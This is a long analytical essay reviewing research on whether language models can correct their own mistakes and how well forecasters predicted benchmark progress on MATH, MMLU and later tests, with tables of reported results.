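The key inflates the gain in two ways. It protects every right answer, so the spoil rate is zero and the score can't fall. It also gives the model extra guesses at the questions it got wrong. CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, has five options per question. Someone who crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would repair a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, which makes half in total. From GPT-3.5's starting score, that would give

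75.8 + (24.2 × 0.5) = 87.9%.

GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the key, so blind guessing could account for almost the whole gain.

Self-Refine reported that revision raised the score on a writing task with set requirements from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its request for feedback explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

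Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request to review on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. None improved on the models' first answers, though the mildest lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by only half a point. They also tested a debate between copies of GPT-3.5, which scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine responses.

This criticism doesn't apply to feedback that would be available in real use. A programmer can run tests without already knowing the correct program, and a simulated household can report that a door is locked.

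### Errors are harder to find than to fix

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) examined which part of self-correction fails. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five artificial tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each. The people who marked four of the tasks needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

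One chain of thought sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but leaves "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. The final answer still includes all four words in the right order, so finding the mistake requires reading each step.

GPT-4 did best, but it correctly identified the first faulty step, or recognized that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2 did so at most 24.7% of the time.

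Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was and had it try again from that step. They kept the steps before the mistake, sampled up to eight replacements for the faulty step until one differed from the original, and had the model generate the remaining steps. To see how much of any improvement came from retrying alone, they repeated the procedure from randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
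|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but "can correct them" is a generous summary. Even with the exact step marked, PaLM 2 repaired fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task, and on most tasks restarting from a random step repaired at least half as many. The effect also depends on the starting score. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the method would raise a score of 50% on the shuffled-objects task to 68.6% but lower a score of 99% to 92.8%.

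A separate model could locate the mistakes. Tyen and colleagues trained a smaller model to do this, using four of the tasks, and tested it on the fifth. It beat PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but never got more than 38% right. Their simulations suggest that it would need to get roughly 60% to 70% right for the repairs to be worthwhile. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first mistake in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution. If models usually point to the wrong step, that may explain why their own hints lowered the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude in Li's experiment.

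### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers by training it on many examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. The model often learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. It also learned to fix the mistakes in the examples, which differed from the ones it made after training.

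Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the second problem, because the model practises on its own mistakes, but not the first. A model can earn the full reward by giving a good first answer and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe, which has two stages:

1. Reward the model for a correct second attempt, and penalise it if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The first attempts still contain plenty of mistakes, so the model has to learn to change them.
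2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus to the second one for progress. The bonus is α × (second result − first result), where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

If α is 2, for example, a second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Repeating the first answer is therefore no longer the easiest way to earn a high reward.

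Here are the results on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Examples of wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |

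Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The 4.4-point gain reflects 29 problems changed from wrong to right and 7 changed from right to wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

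How much self-correction added to the final score depends on the comparison. SCoRe's 64.4% is 11.8 points above the original model's first attempt, but 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts. It is only 2.6 points above the first attempt of a model trained on single attempts, and SCoRe uses twice as many attempts per problem. The effect was larger in programming, where Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved by 12.2 points on HumanEval, from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

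### Reasoning models that check as they go

SCoRe rewards revision explicitly, but *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) found that a model can start re-examining its work without such a reward. The developers trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer and the required layout. As training went on, it wrote longer chains of thought, in which it checked earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one solution from that period, it stopped in the middle of an equation, announced an "aha moment" and started again from the original problem.

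DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, a far larger gain than SCoRe's. The gain can't be attributed to checking alone, because the model also learned better ways to solve problems and had more room to use them. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, the score and response length both jumped.

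### How often does reflection change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated first answers from later checking in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used another model to mark every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first mark as reflection. In a manual check, people accepted 94% of the marks.

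More than 90% of the reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised scores by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Gain from better first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
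| 7 billion parameters | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

Both models already wrote long chains of thought before this training, so the comparison doesn't show what reflection contributed when they first learned to write them. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this gap in a second experiment. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning models' solutions, cut off after either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, with the total amount of training text held equal. The longer solutions produced scores about 4 points higher, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on problems solved several ways seems to teach a model to solve problems more than to fix its mistakes.

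One reason to think these figures understate self-correction is that a model may catch a slip halfway through a solution, before it has an answer to mark. Kang and colleagues' method counts that repair as part of the first answer, not as a self-correction. *FoE* (2026) gives this objection some support. It reports that reflection fixes very few of the errors in reasoning models' solutions, but that genuine corrections are more common in the first solution than in later ones, where the model often rewords a step and continues with the same faulty logic.

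Second, a gain of a few points can remove a large share of the remaining errors. Kang and colleagues tried stopping Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, as soon as a detector found its first answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered the average score from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, the score fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so by this measure the later checking had removed more than half of the errors. On the 2025 AIME, it had removed about a sixth. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too soon, which would exaggerate both figures.

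d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of approach anywhere in the chain of thought, including those before a first answer. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning and examined more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Another model judged whether each solution switched to a different strategy partway through. Only about 6.3% did. The switches did not become more common with training, and solutions that contained one were usually less accurate.

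A model probably changes its approach most often when it is already stuck, so lower accuracy doesn't prove that switching does harm. The models in the study were also weak. Training raised their mathematics scores by 4 to 8 points, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME. The study is good evidence that an abrupt "wait" isn't a reliable sign of insight, but weaker evidence about how large reasoning models behave.

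Developers can also train models directly to reflect better. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on its own successful critiques, then using reinforcement learning to reward useful reflection. This improved accuracy and the quality of the corrections, although models of around 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the fine-tuning. The training may also make a model too cautious, so that it tries to correct valid reasoning.

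### The same error in someone else's words

Some failures to self-correct have little to do with ability. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes in two positions. In one condition, the mistake was part of the user's message. In the other, it stood at the start of the model's own response, as if the model had just written it. One of the simplest examples states that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

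1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's).

A value of 0 means the model corrects both equally well, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own text. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For reasoning models it was close to zero, and in some cases they did slightly better when the error was in their own text.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, about the same as with its reasoning mode on (84.3%). The models could evidently fix these mistakes but usually didn't start correcting them without the added word.

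Tsui attributes this blind spot to the training data. In several widely used fine-tuning collections, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

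Tsui argues that reasoning models score higher partly because they correct errors along the way, which seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' results. They could both be right. Tsui planted the errors, and many were easy to fix. A reasoning model may fix nearly all errors of this kind before it reaches its first answer, leaving little to correct afterwards except mistakes it can't recognise. This would fit Tsui's results for natural errors, where models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when shown them in a user's message.

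Every case in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always changed its answer would not be penalized. The tests therefore show that "Wait" prompts corrections, but not how many right answers it would turn into wrong ones.

### Second looks at newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent results. Five models reviewed their own answers without outside help on three tasks: SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula; BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems; and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each cell shows the score before and after revision. The last row combines two versions of Gemini Pro, with the older one used for HLE.

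| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

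Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems are close to ideal for self-correction. Finding values that satisfy the formula can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into it. No model changed more than 2.1% of its SAT answers from right to wrong. A model can notice an error without outside help if the question contains everything needed to check the answer.

The HLE gains are less convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 11.0% right and then changed more than three-quarters of those answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it also changed 11.0% of all its answers from wrong to right. That looks more like answering again at random than like correction. Guessing among five options would score 20%, and HLE's designers had rejected questions that earlier models could answer, so a model that starts below 20% may improve just by changing its answers. Gemini Pro started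 well above 20%, and its 1.2-point gain was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare the second look with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

Zhang's results are more mixed. Across 29 openly available models and three tests, a second look lowered the score in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The score fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, is probably due more to a poor first attempt than to the second look. Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the previous version of that model, so something in Zhang's set-up must have lowered the first score, much as the weak prompt did for Self-Refine.

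### Deciding when to look again

If having a model reflect on its answers fixes some and spoils others, it would help to use reflection only when the first answer is probably wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this idea on HotpotQA by sampling several answers to each question. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the sampled answers were wrong, and often did harm when at least half were right.

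A model in use can't count its wrong answers, but it can measure its uncertainty. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. They asked their models to reconsider and looked separately at the fifth of the solutions with the highest average entropy. Reconsidering when uncertainty was high added 8.4 points on MATH-500, even though the models' spontaneous changes of approach had not helped.

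Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether a model should revise its first answer, based on that answer and signals such as the model's confidence in it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the classifier decided. But on the causal-reasoning test, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier blocked the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the classifiers were always tested on questions outside their training data.

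## Which of the expected gains arrived, and do they add up?

By the end of June 2023, the best scores had risen about as far as Steinhardt forecast, to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Calculators, retrieval and verifiers contributed nothing to either record, and larger, better-trained models probably accounted for most of the rise. Whether the gains add up depends on which methods are combined. The gains from retrieval and majority voting added up almost exactly in one test, but voting added nothing noticeable to the gain from a good verifier. Developers have since trained models to achieve some of these gains without aids, which raises unaided scores and makes the aids look less useful.

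### The forecast against the result

| | Record in June 2022 | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Record in June 2023 | Place in Steinhardt's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 66th percentile |

The 41st percentile means that Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a score of 69.6% or lower. Both results were close to the middle of his range. Metaculus did slightly better, but the MMLU result was far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters thought likely.

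In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set the MATH record by taking a majority vote over solutions from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. They tested it on only 500 problems, so the score has a standard error of about 2 points, and Steinhardt's median of 73% is within its margin of error.

Steinhardt then estimated where the rise on MATH had come from. His estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3.

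| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority vote | 8 points, up to 25 | about 10, but not eligible |
| More mathematical fine-tuning | about 5 | −1 |
| A better-trained base model | 4 | 4 |
| Better chains of thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | a couple | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

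The largest counted item, 8 points for better chains of thought, is one of the least certain. Lightman and colleagues had the model solve MATH's training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They intended only to make it put each step on its own line, not to teach it new skills. Steinhardt credited this fine-tuning with 8 points because a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%. That is a single result on an easier test, and nobody measured the effect on MATH.

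The −1 reflects the possibility, which he had overlooked, that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. Minerva was trained on an extra 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Lightman and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens, which they had filtered more carefully.

On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record with five solved examples in the prompt. It used no retrieval or improved chain-of-thought prompting, and nobody had documented a gain from a calculator by the deadline. Steinhardt had correctly expected general improvements in language models to produce most of the progress. But his sum of the easy improvements was only 79.2%, about 7 points too low. Extrapolating the past trend at three-quarters of its speed had given 85%, which was much closer.

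### Methods that worked but did not count

The step-level verifier scored 78.2% on the same 500 problems, 8.6 points above the vote. Steinhardt left it out because the forecast's rules did not allow training on the test set, and the verifier had learned from solutions to 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues had added those problems to the 7,500 in the training set because they were collecting labels for several solutions to each problem and feared that the verifier would fit the original 7,500 too closely. They kept the other 500 test problems for testing.

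The exclusion follows the rules, but it doesn't mean the verifier had seen the answers to its test problems. The verifier also beat the vote by 11.6 points on newer exam questions, so the gain was probably real.

GPT-4 Code Interpreter's 84.3% on MATH came in August 2023, after the deadline. Neither 78.2% nor 84.3% would have been a big surprise under Steinhardt's forecast. Straight-line interpolation between the percentiles he published puts them at about the 64th and 80th percentiles.

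Retrieval went uncounted for a different reason. It had helped Atlas a lot on MMLU, but Atlas was much weaker than GPT-4, and the record score reflected only the methods that the best system used. Steinhardt noted that several published techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's score too, but nobody had formally reported trying them on MMLU.

### Should a score with tools count?

The Code Interpreter result started an argument in the comments on Steinhardt's review. One commenter, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, objected to counting any result that relied on a calculator or a script. The contests that supplied many of the problems ban calculators, and the people who took the test for comparison had none. Many problems from the AIME, one of those contests, are also far easier with a computer, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a program can often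 try them all. The commenter argued that a score obtained this way measures the ability to write a simple script and is weak evidence of problem-solving ability. The commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of its source exams allow them.

The argument for counting tool use was that a benchmark should ultimately show what AI systems can do, and real systems can use calculators. A calculator also runs on the same kind of hardware as the model, and a language model could in principle contain a part that works like one. The reply was that a human brain can also be seen as a computing machine, yet people understand that an exam's ban on calculators doesn't cover mental arithmetic.

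They also disagreed about whether a rule against tools existed. Barnett (2021) had posted a similar question on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and a comment there in early 2022 specified that calculators were not allowed. The published rules for Steinhardt's forecast did not mention calculators. They allowed a model to write out its working and to train on anything except the test set. In his reasoning about MATH, Steinhardt had also put the chance that someone would try a calculator at about even, which would make little sense if he thought the rules excluded them.

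The late date is therefore a better reason than the use of code to exclude the 84.3% when scoring this forecast. The objection to code is stronger when the score is meant to measure how well a model reasons. In the remainder problem, a short program removes the need to notice the pattern. Developers now often avoid the dispute by publishing scores with and without tools, as they do for Humanity's Last Exam.

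### Why two gains of 10 points can make 15

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. Method A alone repairs 10 of the wrong answers, and method B alone also repairs 10. Neither spoils any right answers. If five of the repaired questions are the same, the two methods together repair

10 + 10 − 5 = 15 questions,

and the score rises to 75%, not 80%.

The credit each method gets then depends on the order of testing. A researcher will report 10 points for whichever of A and B they add first, and 5 for the other.

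Some overlap is likely even if the methods have nothing in common. If A repairs a share a of the errors and B independently repairs a share b, the share of errors that remain is

(1 − a) × (1 − b).

In the example, each method fixes a quarter of the 40 errors. If the methods fix errors independently of each other, 40 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 22.5 errors would remain, a joint gain of 17.5 points. If the model had started at 80%, each method would have to fix half of the 20 errors to gain 10 points, and under the same assumption 5 errors would remain, a joint gain of 15 points. At 90%, each method would have to fix every error, so the second could add nothing. Gains of the same size therefore overlap more when the starting score is higher.

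Using two methods together can also raise a score by more than the sum of their separate gains. A question might require both a fact the model doesn't know and a multiplication too long for it to do correctly. Neither retrieval nor a calculator alone would be enough, but the two together could produce the right answer.

### What happens when researchers combine them

Fang and colleagues tested majority voting and retrieval, separately and together, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last two columns are calculated from their scores. One adds the two gains, and the other assumes that the two methods fix the same errors only by chance.

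| Test | Neither | Voting | Retrieval | Both | If the gains add up | If they overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| MATH-500 | 48.7% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 62.9% |
| GPQA | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

The gains from retrieval and voting added up almost exactly. On MATH-500 and GPQA, the combination gained slightly more than the sum, though differences of half a point mean little on tests of about 500 questions. The two methods may help each other, because voting can correct an answer only if the right one is the model's most common answer, and a useful retrieved passage can make that true for more questions.

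Fang and colleagues found that retrieval and voting both helped in nearly every group of subjects. There was little sign that retrieval mainly corrected errors in factual subjects and voting those in mathematical ones, so any difference between the errors they correct must lie mostly within subjects.

Voting may still add little to some systems with retrieval. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a test of voting on eight models that answered clinical questions with no documents, with conflicting evidence and with ordinary retrieval. On average, voting changed each measure of accuracy and safety by less than half a point. Carefully chosen evidence helped far more. Voting may have made little difference partly because the models without it always chose the most likely next token, which for a short answer often gives the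 same result as a vote.

The gains from two methods overlap most when both do the same job. A verifier and a majority vote, for example, both choose among the same solutions. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, voting alone improved on a single solution, but weighting the vote by the verifier's scores did not noticeably improve on the verifier alone.

Running code and sampling many solutions also seem to fix many of the same errors on easy problems. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4's GSM8K score as 92.0% with an ordinary chain of thought. A prompting method that sampled 40 solutions without running code reached 96.5%, and Code Interpreter with checks and a vote over five solutions reached 97.0%. Code still had a practical benefit, because the method that used it needed only five samples instead of 40.

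On MATH, Zhou and colleagues gained 27.5 points by adding code, then 3.9 by adding checking and another 10.8 by adding voting. These figures depend on the order in which they added the methods, as in the example of methods A and B. Code might have added less to a model that already used voting. Researchers would need to test all eight combinations of code, retrieval and voting on the same model to separate their effects completely, and none of these experiments included all eight.

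### How training absorbs a gain

A method that first helps from outside can later become part of the model. In a common version of this process, developers:

1. have a model solve many problems with the aid;
2. keep the solutions that reach the right answer;
3. fine-tune the model on those solutions, so that it learns to write similar ones without the aid.

The model's score without the aid then rises. The aid may still help, but it has fewer errors left to correct, so its measured gain can shrink even though the original idea succeeded.

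Chain of thought is the clearest case. In 2022, Wei and colleagues got PaLM to write out its reasoning by putting worked examples in the prompt. Later that year, other researchers fine-tuned a model on its own worked solutions, which produced the 8-point gain on GSM8K that Steinhardt cited. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on correct solutions, which had a similar effect but may not have added the full 8 points. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that scored about 95% on MATH.

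That was roughly 10 points more than GPT-4 had reached 13 months earlier with code, checks and a vote over 16 solutions. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the model learning to do what those aids did, because o1 was a different model with different training. But it does show how quickly a new model can overtake an older one that uses several aids.

Steinhardt's 2022 post mentioned fine-tuning as one way to improve chains of thought, but he later wrote that he had probably been thinking more of improvements made while a model answers. In his review, he noted that companies might make such fine-tuning a standard step without reporting it.

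Training can also match the gain from majority voting. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models on their own solutions. After three rounds, Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba did better on medical exam questions with one solution than the earlier versions did with a vote over five. Voting still improved the newly trained models' results.

Running code is harder for a model to absorb, because it can learn when to write a program but still needs an interpreter to run it. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) first tried telling two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to use code. This failed, perhaps because training had made the models unlikely to depart from their usual format. Another model, with much less reasoning training, followed the instruction, but its code was often irrelevant or only repeated a calculation it had already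 done.

Moshkov and colleagues therefore filtered 1.2 million of its solutions down to 15,000 in which code was useful, for example to run a search too long to write out. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B on these, had it write more, and repeated the process with another model until they had 1.7 million solutions. The models also learned to keep to a stated limit on the number of times they could run code.

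Moshkov and colleagues also used voting to produce training data. When a problem had no known answer, they treated the most common answer among the sampled solutions as correct. They then trained the models to compare several solutions and pick the best. The finished models can reason in words, use code or choose among solutions, depending on the prompt. An intermediate version with 14 billion parameters won a competition in April 2025 by solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems. It used code but not the trained selection method, which the team could not add in time.

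### Did later forecasts do better?

In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for MATH was also 83% by June 2024 and 88% by June 2025. If tools count, GPT-4 Code Interpreter passed the first figure ten months early. Barnett's question, which covered results up to the end of 2024, closed with a best score of 94.8%. The crowd had therefore expected 12% of the problems to remain unsolved in mid-2025, but the best model was missing only about 5% six months earlier.

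For MMLU, the median forecasts were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Scores had much less room to exceed these forecasts. GPT-4 was already within 1.6 points of the 2024 forecast by 2023, and the 2025 forecast was about a point below the 94.07% that Fang and colleagues take as the ceiling.

Other forecasters were more cautious. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast among AI experts was a score of 80% on MATH in 2024. The superforecasters, generalists with strong records in predicting world events, initially saw only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. Some of them may not have known about Minerva, which had just reached 50.3%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, warned in 2023 that many experts would soon be surprised again.

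Forecasts for 2025 were better on average. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the best scores at the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
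| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, although the score rose twentyfold from 2%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% around the time of the survey, so some respondents may have based their forecasts on that score instead of 2%.

Later forecasts were less accurate. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but models reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts had been higher than most. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated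 progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged gains at low scores by thinking in points instead of ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. A forecaster who adds up gains in points, as Steinhardt's group did in 2022, can easily make the same mistake on a new and difficult benchmark.
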